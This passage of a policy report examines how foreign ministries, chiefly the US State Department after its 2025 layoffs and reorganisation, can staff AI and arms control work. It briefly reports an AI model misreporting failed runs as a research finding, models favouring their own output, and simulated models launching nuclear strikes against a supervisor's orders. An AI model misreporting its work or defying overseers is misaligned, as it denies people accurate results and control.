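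Staff losses also affect the people who stay. In AFSA's 2025 survey, 61% of respondents said the losses had made their workloads significantly heavier, and 64% said key projects had stopped or fallen behind, according to Axios' *Dangerously low* (2025). Nearly a third planned to leave. In 2022, about a quarter said they might leave before completing a full career.

That last comparison may overstate the problem. The Institute for the Study of Diplomacy's *New Research Highlights Retention Issues at the State Department* describes an earlier survey by Harvard graduates, which found that 31% of Foreign Service staff were seriously considering leaving. Of those 797 people, only 247 planned to leave within a year. The surveys asked different questions, and unhappy staff may be more likely to answer a union's questionnaire, so personnel records are better evidence of staff losses than stated intentions.

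The experience of dismissed State Department staff also suggests that the shortage is not simply due to a lack of qualified applicants. The Department is recruiting again, and in October 2026 it opened a pilot programme to hire outsiders at mid-career. But Heckman (2026) reports in *State Department seeks mid-career hires to join its ranks after widespread layoffs* that former employees it laid off have had little luck in the hiring process. The Department had already selected and trained these people. Not all of them would suit the vacancies, and few are likely to be AI specialists, but more people with general diplomatic experience seem to be available than the Department is willing or able to rehire.

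### Testing the remedies

**Science in the entrance examination.** The Foreign Service Officer Test has changed considerably since 2023, but not in the way the Board proposed. In October 2025 the State Department added a section on logic and reasoning and dropped the one on situational judgement, according to its notice *Register for the Foreign Service Officer Test (FSOT) by October 16!* (2025). People who had passed the old version and were waiting for a job had to take the new one, according to FedManager's *State Department Launches New Foreign Service Officer Test; Retakes Required*. A further revision in April 2026 removed questions that the administration associated with diversity policy, according to CBS News' *State Department overhauls Foreign Service Officer Test*. The State Department now lists general knowledge, English grammar, US history and foreign policy, and logical reasoning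 as the test's subjects, but not science.

The logic section may help a little. It asks candidates to find flaws in an argument and identify its assumptions, which is much of what an official needs to assess a vendor's claim of 99% accuracy. Adding science questions would cost almost nothing, but the benefit would be slow and indirect. Someone who joins this year at 25 may take 15 years to lead a delegation and may have forgotten their chemistry by then. The examination also selects only Foreign Service officers, so it would not bring technical experts into the civil service. It contributes a little to the supply of people with both kinds of knowledge but does not address the other three problems.

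**Fellowships and fast hiring.** The US government has gone further here, though not specifically for arms control. In December 2023 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal human resources agency, let agencies hire for several AI-related occupations without the usual ranking of applicants. Two years later it announced the US Tech Force, which aims to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. The salaries are high by federal standards, and candidates don't have to commit to a government career.

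Both schemes address pay and delay, but an arms control office still needs a post to offer. Clearance can also take up much of a fellowship. If a fellow starts a two-year term without clearance and the investigation takes eight months, that leaves 16 months to read the classified evidence, learn the treaty and do useful work. Starting the investigation before the fellow arrives would help, as would letting good fellows move into permanent posts.

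**Longer internships** of six to nine months give a student time to follow a question from the laboratory to a diplomatic meeting, which a summer rarely does. A computer science student could test an image detector and then help to write the delegation's questions about it. Internships are cheap and could increase the number of people who know both AI and arms control. But if a security clearance takes eight months, most internships would end before it was granted. Students would need to apply well in advance or work on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images and published AI evaluations, which would give them plenty to do. The investment is wasted if the office has no junior post to offer at the end.

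Retention bonuses are for experts who would otherwise leave for more money. Federal rules already let an agency pay a civil servant up to 25% of basic salary to stay. But managers seldom know who is about to resign, so they pay many people who would have stayed anyway. If an office with ten specialists on $160,000 each offers them all a 15% bonus, it spends $240,000 a year. If three were going to leave and the bonus persuades one of them to stay, the office has spent that whole sum to keep one specialist for a year. That could still be worth it if that person is the only one who understands the monitoring data, but a bonus for that person alone would cost $24,000.

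Bonuses can't keep staff whom the government has dismissed, and they may do little to keep those who have lost confidence in their leaders. The union titled its survey report *Trust is Gone* (2026), and its president wrote there about diplomats' safety and their freedom to speak candidly. Still, nearly two-thirds of respondents would choose the career again. The work still seems to appeal to them, and better management might keep them more cheaply than bonuses would.

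**Pay for technical skills.** A diplomat who passes a test in a difficult language can receive a pay supplement for as long as the skill is current. The Board wanted a similar supplement for technology skills, which would encourage existing staff to learn them and make government service more attractive to people who already have them. It would also cost less than a general pay rise. If 20 officials in a bureau of 200 qualified for an extra $15,000 each, the total would be $300,000, compared with $3 million if everyone received it.

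The test is the hard part. French changes slowly enough that an examiner can use much the same scale for decades, but an AI certificate from 2022 would be little evidence that someone can interpret an evaluation of a 2026 model. The Department would have to keep revising the examination and ask people to retake it, perhaps every two years. It would also need to test the skills the work requires, since an official who can calculate how many false alarms a detector will raise may be more useful to a delegation than one who can write good code. Under the British allowance, the institute assesses each candidate for a particular job instead of using a standard test, which is practical for a small specialist body but harder for a whole foreign service.

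There is little public evidence on whether the State Department has adopted the Board's ideas on internships, bonuses or skill pay for this work. None of the remedies has a strong record in arms control offices. The British institute's recruitment is encouraging, but the pay, the mission and the employer all changed together, so it is hard to tell which of them attracted staff.

Rehiring lost staff may be the cheapest remedy, because they are already trained. In July 2026, Democratic lawmakers promoted a bill that would let forced-out Foreign Service officers rejoin without retaking the entrance test (Newhouse 2026, *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say U.S. is paying the price*). Returning officers would bring back their experience, but the bill wouldn't create jobs for them, and those who have settled into other careers may not want to come back.

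### Whether AI tools could do the work instead

These remedies are slow. A minister could reasonably ask why the government should spend years recruiting analysts when it can buy a subscription to an AI model. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% of the 1,106 employed US adults surveyed said AI already handled at least one task they used to hand to a coworker or contractor.

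Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has also tested whether AI models could replace its own staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published by Kelly Hong in November 2026, gives the results for six recent models on tasks that Epoch's employees do. Graders marked the work by hand against the standard Epoch expects of a human, and no model met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two score roughly the same on Epoch's index of standard AI tests. A ministry that chose between them by their published test scores would have missed this difference.

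A score of 65% means that the work satisfied 65% of the items on the marking sheet, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that these may be the easy items. It doesn't mean that a ministry could dismiss 65% of its staff, because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. If the mistakes are subtle, this can take nearly as long as doing the work.

One failure from their October tests would be dangerous in verification. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It did not notice its error and reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. An assistant that made the same kind of mistake with satellite images could fail to process the cloudy ones and report that nothing was happening at those sites. An experienced analyst would probably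 notice that all the sites reported as inactive were under cloud. In the November tests, models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to rely on a second AI model to check the first.

The tests also partly support the minister. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, a skill that inspectors would need if states agreed to limit AI. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October tests because a model could usually do it on the first try. Models are also improving quickly. In February, an Epoch researcher tried to hand over his own job to AI, which failed on every task. In October the best models averaged 65%, and a month later Fable 5.2 scored well above that.

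Epoch's October round used only 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), and none involved a weapons treaty. In a much broader study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), workers judged AI output on more than 3,000 tasks from the labour market. Fortune (2026) reports that models from late 2025 produced minimally sufficient work on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of producing superior work never exceeded 50%. Newer models would presumably do better.

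In arms control, minimally sufficient work is often good enough for sorting alerts or finding old trade records, where an analyst will look again before anyone acts, but evidence that one government uses to accuse another requires superior work. In the earlier example of 10,000 industrial sites, investigating the alerts took nearly five analysts a full year. If an AI assistant gathered the records and drafted the reports, cutting the human work on each alert from ten days to four, the office would need only two analysts, but they would have to be skilled enough to catch the assistant's mistakes.

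Governments will still need people for some work even if AI models become much more reliable. A government that uses a company's AI model to assess the same company's safety claims doesn't get an independent opinion. Diplomats also depend on personal relationships to build other delegations' trust in their government. An AI model can draft a proposal, but it can't build that trust. In AFSA's *The State of the U.S. Foreign Service* (2026), 65% of respondents said recent policy changes had damaged such relationships, more than named any other area.

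For the next few years, AI tools will probably reduce the need for analysts who do routine work more than the need for people who test the tools, judge the results and negotiate. This creates a problem for hiring, because beginners learn through routine work. An analyst who has looked at several hundred pesticide factories is more likely to notice when the software has mislabeled one as a weapons plant. A ministry that uses AI for all its screening will need another way to give junior staff that experience.

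## How foreign ministries organise AI and arms control work

A ministry that hires an AI specialist can place that person in the arms control office, in a technology office that serves the whole ministry, or on the staff of a special envoy, a senior official who handles one subject and reports directly to the minister. The choice affects who sees a proposal first, who can delay it and who has to answer for the decision.

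### One proposal in three ministries

Suppose the government that offered its plant-detecting program at the chemical weapons meeting proposes a year later that the treaty body run it on images of every member's territory. Members have six weeks to respond. Before a delegation can vote, its ministry needs to know how often the program is wrong, whether an alert would count as evidence under the treaty, and what the images might reveal about the country's own military sites.

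If the AI specialist works in the arms control office, the official responsible for chemical weapons can show them the proposal the same morning. The specialist knows the treaty, so the ministry is likely to ask the proposing government the right questions. But the office probably has only one such person. If they are in Geneva for a fortnight of talks on autonomous weapons, the proposal has to wait. Nobody else in the office can catch a mistake in their advice, and after a few years away from technical work they may be out of date.

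A technology office can employ ten specialists, who check each other's work and talk to companies every week. It also has to serve colleagues who deal with trade and export controls, so a question about chemical weapons may have to wait while the office works on a trade agreement. Some of its staff may lack the clearance to read the intelligence files. Staff may also answer the wrong question, reporting that an AI program is well engineered when the delegation needed to know whether sceptical governments would accept its alerts.

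The two offices then have to agree on the delegation's instructions. At the US State Department, the offices with a stake in a document approve its wording before it goes to the leadership, and any one of them can stall it by not replying. In the transcript of a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, *Arms Control, International Security, and U.S. Assistance to Europe* (2025), one former official, Yleem Poblete, testified that officials had manipulated this process to advance personal agendas. Poblete, who ran the verification bureau in President Trump's first term, said that some assistant secretaries' approvals had changed before the papers reached the secretary.

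A special envoy can get the minister's decision and call an allied government on the same day. But an envoy with only a handful of staff may accept an AI program too hastily, before anyone has asked the chemical weapons experts who will have to deal with its false alarms for years. Schwartz and Wier (2025), in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans for Reorganizing the State Department*, write that under both parties, envoys have often led major arms control and nonproliferation negotiations and have sometimes ignored the Department's own experts. An envoy's office is also easy to abolish, because it often depends on one minister's interest in the subject.

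A ministry that can hire only one specialist should probably put that person in the arms control office. It can ask a university to test a program, but it can't easily find someone at short notice who knows both the treaty and the software. A larger ministry can support a technology office, as long as one named official is responsible for answering the delegation by a fixed date.

### Twenty-five years of moving offices

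At the start of 2025, the US State Department had all three arrangements. Its arms control bureau worked on controlling new military technologies, including AI. A special envoy coordinated policy on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. The Department also had a cyber bureau, an office for scientific cooperation and a science adviser.

US arms control offices have moved many times. The United States set up an independent Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961 and folded it into the State Department in 1999, under a new under secretary for arms control and international security. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, counts four reshuffles since the late 1990s. In 2005 the Bush administration merged the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus but kept verification separate. In 2010 the Obama administration moved several of the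 merged bureau's offices into the verification bureau.

Senator Richard Lugar opposed the 2010 change because it put arms control and verification in a single bureau. In a combined bureau, officials who have spent years negotiating a treaty may be slow to conclude that the other side is breaking it. But negotiators who work apart from verification experts may agree to terms that nobody can check. These risks may be why successive administrations have kept moving the same offices back and forth.

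### The 2025 reorganisation

In April 2025 Secretary Rubio announced a plan to merge the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus again, this time with verification included. The State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) set out the details in May. It covers more than 300 bureaus and offices and includes changes that affect work on AI and arms control.

| Work | Home in early 2025 | Home under the plan |
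|---|---|---|
| Arms control and verification | Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability | New Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation |
| Stopping the spread of weapons | Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation | The same new bureau |
| Technology diplomacy, including AI | Special envoy, science cooperation office and science adviser | Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy |
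| Hostile uses of AI and other new technology | No single bureau | New Bureau of Emerging Threats |
| The centre that exchanges treaty notifications with other governments | Arms control bureau | Bureau of Intelligence and Research |

The merged bureau was to have 13 offices. Three would handle arms control, verification and the reassurance of allies. Most of the others would deal with sanctions, export controls and assistance programmes.

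The under secretary for arms control would oversee both the merged bureau and Emerging Threats, and would also take over counterterrorism and the fight against drug trafficking. But the cyber bureau, which was to inherit the technology envoy's work, would report to the under secretary for economic affairs. In the plant-detection case, one bureau would know the treaty, another would know how a hostile state might misuse the program, and a third would have the AI specialists. If the cyber bureau disagreed with the other two, someone above both under secretaries would have to settle it.

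The 2025 plan gave the under secretary more to bargain with, but it also strengthened the regional bureaus, which manage relations with particular countries. Schwartz and Wier argue that these bureaus have always sidelined arms control. As an example, they cite the Biden administration's decision in its last days to remove three Indian nuclear organisations from an export control list, even though India had not offered them for IAEA safeguards. They think a more powerful under secretary might have prevented this.

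### The argument over the merger

Under Secretary DiNanno argued for the new structure before the Senate in March 2026. He said that the two old bureaus had often disagreed and that one assistant secretary, Christopher Yeaw, now led both sets of staff. Schwartz and Wier, who both served as deputy assistant secretaries in the Department, partly support his case. They say that both bureaus had offices working on biological weapons and multilateral nuclear affairs, and that foreigners found the division between them hard to understand. Schwartz and Wier also doubt that losing one assistant secretary would do much harm, since the main obstacle to new agreements is that Russia and China don't want them.

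They were less sure about resources. The under secretary's own staff was the smallest of its kind in 2024, and the next smallest was almost 50% larger. They wrote that how well the Department supported its experts would matter much more than whether it merged them.

Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, reported the opposite view among current and former officials. One assistant secretary has less time than two, and an under secretary who also oversees counterterrorism and drug control has less time for treaties. DiNanno testified that he oversees five bureaus with a combined budget of $9.1 billion, most of it foreign assistance. The Association opposed the plan from the week Rubio announced it, in *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?*. Its opposition is unsurprising because it exists to promote arms control, but the argument about time doesn't depend on that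 position.

The old arms control bureau already covered military AI, and the technology envoy coordinated the rest, so DiNanno's other claim is harder to accept as he worded it. He said that the Department previously "did not anticipate or respond to" the ways adversaries could turn new technology into weapons, and that Emerging Threats closed this gap. It would be fairer to say that nobody was in charge of the whole subject. Poblete had made a similar case a year earlier, urging that the under secretary's responsibilities include AI, cyberspace, outer space and the seabed.

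### Which experts left

On 11 July 2025 the US State Department sent layoff notices to 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers (Lee, 2025, *Days after Supreme Court go-ahead, State Department fires over 1,300 employees*). Rubio said the aim was to remove positions, not people, and that some positions were already empty or about to be. There seems to be no public count of how many of the dismissed staff worked on arms control, so the details have to come from people who worked there and from reporters who spoke to them.

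The best-documented loss is the office for multilateral disarmament. Mark Goodman, a nuclear scientist who had retired from the State Department a few months earlier, wrote in The Steady State's *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025) that the Department had eliminated the whole office. The Washington Post's *U.S. State Department Fires More than 1,300 Employees* (2025) also reported cuts among senior officials responsible for multilateral nuclear diplomacy and for chemical weapons. Goodman was probably referring to the Office of Multilateral and Nuclear Affairs. An old State Department advertisement for a job there, *Foreign Affairs Officer*, lists representing the United States at disarmament conferences among the duties.

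Goodman wrote that the Department had also closed the office that led its work on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. Alex Bell, a former State Department official who now runs the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told the Post that the cuts had removed key experts on nuclear testing, verification and ending the production of material for bombs. Goodman and Bell both opposed the layoffs, and neither gave numbers.

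A loss of expertise like this may not show on the Department's organisation chart. A dismissed adviser on chemical and biological weapons, who has a doctorate in physical science, described one case anonymously in The Foreign Service Journal (2025). The layoffs removed nearly all the working-level federal posts in the adviser's office, but the office stayed on the chart because a statute requires it to exist. Similar offices in the same bureau lost nobody, not even staff still on probation. A retired official wrote in an earlier issue of the journal that the office for multilateral nonproliferation was not directly affected.

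The layoffs in the technology offices are better documented, because reporters could compare them with the plan that Congress had received. That plan would close the science cooperation office and the technology envoy's office and move their work to the cyber bureau. FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated* reports that about 17 people at the science office lost their jobs, including contractors, as did most of the envoy's subject experts. Some science staff had spent their last weeks handing over their work to colleagues elsewhere, then learned that the Department was dismissing some of those colleagues too.

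The cyber bureau was supposed to gain AI specialists and quantum scientists from these offices. Instead, it lost some of its own staff. Nextgov/FCW's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* reports that the bureau's office for bilateral and regional affairs lost about five people, roughly half the team. GAO, Congress's audit office, had already warned in *Cyber Diplomacy* that the bureau might struggle to secure enough trained staff.

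The Department told FedScoop that it had tailored the layoffs to protect core functions, that many of the closed offices were outdated or duplicated others, and that it was moving essential staff elsewhere. Merry Walker, a diplomat who had worked for the technology envoy, agreed there was duplication and could see the logic of reorganising. But Walker was surprised that the Department dismissed its AI teams while the White House was calling AI a priority.

 

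In September 2025 eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Rubio to ask which nuclear and chemical weapons experts had left, and which remaining officials had experience negotiating with Russia or China. They also asked who would now represent the United States at the OPCW, the CTBTO and the Geneva disarmament talks. They requested answers by 20 October in the letter, which the Office of Rep. John Garamendi published. There appears to be no public reply.

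### The record since the merger

The United States continued to attend the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum of some 65 countries, although Goodman had warned that nobody with the necessary experience would be left to guide US work there. Newsday reports that Yeaw, an assistant secretary, addressed the conference in person and pressed other governments to draw China and Russia into talks. The speech doesn't show how many experts helped to prepare it or who could answer a technical objection afterwards. Such expertise matters for this year's quiet meetings with China about alleged nuclear tests, because Bell says the Department cut key experts on testing, among other subjects.

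DiNanno told the Senate that the merged bureau had brought one civil nuclear cooperation agreement into force, finished negotiating five more, and sent other governments over 100 formal requests to stop shipments that could help missile programmes. Visa refusals to protect sensitive technology more than doubled in 2025, but the merger took place halfway through that year. Most of these results concern trade and export controls, and none shows whether the Department has become better or worse at judging evidence that a state is breaking a treaty. The bureau is leading the plan for an AI system to check compliance with the biological weapons ban, and this work will test its technical staff more directly.

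The State Department formally launched the Bureau of Emerging Threats in March 2026. Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* lists five offices, for cyber security, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. Its head, Anny Vu, had recently run the US embassy in Beijing, according to JNS's *State Department launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. The main concrete result DiNanno reported for the bureau was an inspection of a Chinese research station in Antarctica, the first American visit there under the Antarctic Treaty since 2012. For AI, he described aims, such as promoting American AI security as an international standard and penalising adversaries who misuse the technology. These aims have more to do with competing against rivals than with agreeing limits with them.

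The new Emerging Threats bureau still overlaps with the cyber bureau. DiNanno said that Emerging Threats leads on cyber security "alongside" the cyber bureau, and a former cyber diplomat warned in Inside Cybersecurity's *Ex-cyber diplomat* (2026) that the new bureau may conflict with the existing structure.

Funding is easier to trace than staffing, but the figures can mislead. The State Department's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) lists about $30.0 million for the two old bureaus combined in fiscal year 2025 and an estimated $18.4 million for the merged bureau in 2026, which is 39% less. These figures can't show how much the arms control work itself lost, because the Department pays most salaries from a central account and moved the bureaus' administrative work to a shared office, which has $11.2 million of its own and also serves other bureaus.

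Emerging Threats, the bureau that now handles AI threats, had an estimated budget of $4.3 million in 2026, and the Department asked Congress for $3.8 million for 2027. Within a year of dismissing its AI teams, the Department also requested 32 new civil service posts, to be shared among Emerging Threats, the under secretary's office, the bureau for military affairs and possibly others. The request doesn't specify how many of the 32 would be technical experts.

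The next secretary of state could undo all of these changes. Before the merger, Congress had written only one part of the two old bureaus into law, an assistant secretary's position. A House bill of September 2025, *To provide for the International Security Affairs authorities of the Department of State* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), would write the under secretary's wider remit, including emerging threats, into law. That would make another reorganisation harder, whether or not the current structure works.

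### Other governments

Britain keeps its strongest AI testing team outside the foreign ministry. The AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while the Counter-Proliferation and Arms Control Centre brings together staff from the foreign and defence ministries. This separation lets the institute concentrate on testing models and recruit people who would never apply to be diplomats. But arms control staff with a question about an AI monitoring proposal have to take it to another ministry, and the institute may put its own priorities first.

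China's foreign ministry has a Department of Arms Control, and Chinese diplomats presented a position paper on military AI at a conventional weapons conference in Geneva in December 2021. But when China and the United States held their first government talks on AI risks, in May 2024, neither government put its arms control office in charge. The head of the Chinese ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, and a White House official and the State Department's acting technology envoy led the American side.

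The Netherlands and South Korea have taken a narrower approach, in which the foreign and defence ministries work together on one subject. The Netherlands hosted the first international summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host, and Seoul held the second in September 2024. That December the two countries secured a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI. Neither has a staff comparable to the State Department's, but their summits produced voluntary commitments, which a ministry can organise without being able to verify compliance.

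## Borrowing experts from laboratories, universities and companies

A ministry with one AI specialist can't test the plant-detecting program on its own. It needs satellite pictures of pesticide factories and six weeks' work from a chemist and a few people who know machine learning. Most foreign ministries wouldn't hire such a team permanently, so they have to borrow one.

Governments draw on outside experts in five main ways. A ministry can create a liaison post, in which one of its own officials stays in touch with a laboratory or company. It can arrange a secondment, which is a temporary posting of an expert from one organisation to another. It can also consult a standing advisory panel, pay for research under contract, or keep a part-time reserve of people it can call up.

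| Arrangement | Who usually pays | Who needs a clearance | How an answer reaches the negotiator | What the ministry loses at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison post | The ministry | The official, who normally has one | The official asks outside experts and passes on the answer | Personal contacts, when the official changes jobs |
| Secondment | The home employer, the ministry or both | The visitor, to see secret evidence | The visitor works in the office or joins the delegation | Whatever the visitor didn't write down |
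| Advisory panel | The ministry pays for support staff, and members often serve unpaid | Members who see secret material | In a report, often months later | The panel's memory, if a minister dismisses it |
| Research contract | The ministry or another agency | Nobody, if the data is public | Through an official who can judge the result | The people who know how the software works |
| Part-time reserve | The ministry, for the time served | Each reservist, even between postings | The reservist joins the delegation | Little, if the same person returns |

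When time is short, often only experts who already hold a security clearance can help, because getting a new one takes too long. For example, if a delegation has to vote in six weeks, only experts who are already cleared can examine classified images before the vote.

It is easy to underestimate what a government loses when a borrowed expert goes home. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) lists trained staff, routines, professional relationships and the capacity to prepare for negotiations among the things the US has lost. A borrowed expert's departure causes some of the same losses. The damage is smaller if the expert leaves instructions for rerunning the test and introduces a successor.

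### Weapons laboratories and defence agencies

The US Department of Energy's national laboratories employ thousands of scientists who already hold security clearances, and arms control negotiators have relied on such people for decades. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the similar-looking SS-25. Experts developed equipment that could tell the two missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

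The laboratories' parent agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), has also worked with Anthropic on a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. The NNSA supplied warning signs, and Anthropic used them to write artificial conversations to train the filter. This let the NNSA keep its weapons data secret and Anthropic keep its users' conversations private. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the filter had caught about 95% of the dangerous test questions without flagging any harmless ones. But the test used only a few hundred prompts, too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 1%.

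The State Department's International Security Advisory Board proposed in 2023 that staff rotate between the Department and the national laboratories. This wouldn't need a new law, because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act already lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and national laboratories for up to two years, extendable to four, and negotiate who pays their salaries. There seems to be no public record of the Department creating a rotation programme in response. DiNanno told the Senate that the arms control bureau was working with other agencies on the biological weapons ban, but gave no figures for borrowed staff.

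A rotation can also hurt a diplomat's career if the promotion panel gives little credit for a year at a laboratory. The *Foreign Service Modernization Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced in June, has a section on protecting "external training, education, and details". ("Detail" is the US government's word for a secondment.)

Laboratories have interests of their own. In 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, which design American nuclear weapons, met President Carter and argued against a comprehensive test ban, saying they needed tests to keep the weapons reliable. Few people knew more about the question, but a ban would have ended a large part of their laboratories' work.

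### Government AI institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can test some companies' models before release. The American centre's remit includes testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The British government put an initial £100 million into the task force that became its institute, while Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American centre in 2024.

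An institute can give a delegation a second opinion. If a company reports that its new model gives little help with nerve agents, the institute's chemists could test the model with its filters off and tell the delegation whether they agree. Most of the institute's staff would never need to attend a negotiation, as long as one of them could explain the result to someone who does.

This access has mostly depended on voluntary agreements, so a company that dislikes how diplomats used a finding could offer less access next time. It may also restrict who can see the results. Before relying on an institute, a ministry should settle whether its negotiators can read the full findings and what they may tell other governments.

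### Universities and think tanks

Some university scientists come to work inside the ministry. The State Department's *AAAS Science & Technology* describes fellowships through which the American Association for the Advancement of Science places scientists and engineers in the department, where they work on policy from its development to its evaluation. A fellow typically stays for a year or two, which is enough time to correct a delegation's instructions before they go out, but the fellow may leave before the negotiation finishes.

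The Department also gets research from students through its Diplomacy Lab, which offers universities a list of questions to work on. The Mershon Center (2026) at Ohio State University lists topics including how diplomatic missions should prepare for foreign influence campaigns that use AI. Students can do this work without a security clearance, but they follow the academic calendar. A class that starts on a question in September may not answer it until December, too late for a delegation that votes in October.

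Research contracts can support larger projects. In 2019 the NNSA awarded a group of universities led by the University of Michigan $25 million over five years for work on monitoring and verification. Graduate students also train under such contracts, and some later join the laboratories. For the plant-detecting program, the ministry should require the university to hand over its code and test pictures and to answer the delegation's questions until the vote. Otherwise the ministry's staff may be unable to use the university's report, even if it is excellent.

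A ministry can instead lend its staff to outside institutions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *State Department Fellowship on Technology Diplomacy*, established in 2024, gives a Department employee a year at the think tank to research technology policy. The employee brings that knowledge back to the Department, although a single fellowship can't change the skills of a whole bureau.

### Advisory panels

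Panels of outside advisers are cheap. The State Department's Defense Trade Advisory Group can have up to 50 members and costs about $230,700 a year, or roughly $4,600 per place, according to PRIA's *State Department Renews Defense Trade Advisory Group Membership* (2026). Members receive no pay or travel costs, which probably favours people from industry, because a defence company can treat an employee's airfare as a business expense while an academic may have to find the money.

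Federal advisory committees are also easy to close. The American Institute of Physics notes that many have no basis in statute, so agency leaders can eliminate them. The International Security Advisory Board is safer because a law provides for it. Even so, the State Department's *Renewal of International Security Advisory Board* limits its charter to two years, and the Department can end it sooner.

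In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security listed its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board among the panels it would terminate (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*, 2025). The next month the Department of Defense, whose leaders wanted "fresh thinking", ended the service of most of its outside advisers (*Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members*, 2025). The members of the new Defense Policy Board became public only in June 2026 (Jamison, *Pete Hegseth Unveils New Defense Policy Board Members*, 2026). In July the Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, named 20 advisers, some of them from AI and cybersecurity (Edwards, *DOE Names New Members to Secretary of Energy Advisory Board*, 2026).

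New ministers can reasonably expect to choose their own advisers, and new members may know more about current AI. But if a negotiation takes place between one panel and the next, the delegation has no panel to consult.

### Liaison with AI companies

The Advisory Board wanted the State Department to assign specific officers to deal with AI companies. Denmark had done something similar in 2017, when it sent an ambassador to Silicon Valley. The closest American equivalent was probably the technology envoy's office, which lost most of its subject experts in the 2025 layoffs. There appears to be no public record of the Department assigning specific officers to this work for arms control.

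Appointing a cleared official as the government's contact for an AI company would be one of the cheapest proposals to try. If the company's security staff noticed one night that a customer in another country was asking its model how to make a nerve agent, they could phone the official, who would know which colleagues to alert. The official could also find the right engineer when a delegation has a question about the company's tests. An official who spends years with one company may start to share its outlook, so the ministry should occasionally appoint a new one and keep notes of the meetings.

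The Board also wanted company staff to take part in export-control decisions and negotiations. Industry can already advise on export rules through the defence trade group, but helping to decide who gets a licence would be a much larger role.

### The diplomatic reserve

The Board's last proposal for borrowing people, a part-time diplomatic reserve, has reached Congress in a different form. The *Diplomatic Reserve Corps Pilot Program Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the State Department to recruit at least 250 reservists in the first year and allow it to add up to 250 more in each of the next three. The Foreign Service Modernization Act contains the same pilot.

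Under the bill, only retired members of the Foreign Service could join the reserve, and the Department would call them up mainly for crises such as wars, evacuations and natural disasters. At most 30% could serve at the top two grades below the Senior Foreign Service, and the rest would rank lower. The reserve might bring back some former treaty negotiators, but not machine learning engineers. The bill mentions outside technical experts only as a group that the final report should consider admitting later.

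The timetable is odd too. The Department would have nine months to set up the pilot, which would expire three years after the bill became law. If the Department used all nine months, the pilot would last 27 months and its final report would be due nine months after it ended. The planned third round of expansion would never happen.

A separate bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would create a permanent corps that recruits more widely and whose members can work at headquarters without counting towards staffing limits. Provisions printed in the Congressional Record (2025) called only for a report on the idea. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

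A reserve of working AI experts would suit arms control better, because they would keep up with the field through their main jobs and could return for each round of talks. But they would need clearances that stay valid between call-ups, and many would spend the rest of the year working for companies that the talks might affect.

### The case for AI researchers as leaders

All these arrangements treat technical experts as people who help diplomats. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, want AI researchers to help lead the work on new methods of diplomacy and verification. They start from the premise that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, because rivals can both gain from limiting weapons that make war more likely. But they argue that existing methods can't handle the dangers of military AI, which nobody has fully understood or formally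 defined.

Fujimoto and Benz's best evidence concerns measurement. Any trained expert can check a neutron reading from a missile against an agreed standard, but no comparable instrument can show that an AI model won't do something harmful later. Although researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside models, Fujimoto and Benz say these methods can't yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept, and rival governments would be harder to convince.

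Fujimoto and Benz also cite two studies of language models in simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4, play national decision-makers. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models and found that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Fujimoto and Benz infer that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if militaries deployed these models now.

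That goes too far. Inspectors could check some limits on weapons without predicting an AI model's decisions, just as they have always counted missiles without knowing whether a president would lie or act rashly. The models in both studies are also old, and a simulation isn't a test of a system that a military has prepared for the job. Still, the results are a good reason to keep such models away from launch decisions. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that rivals might each want the other to keep humans in control, though this would be easier to promise than to verify.

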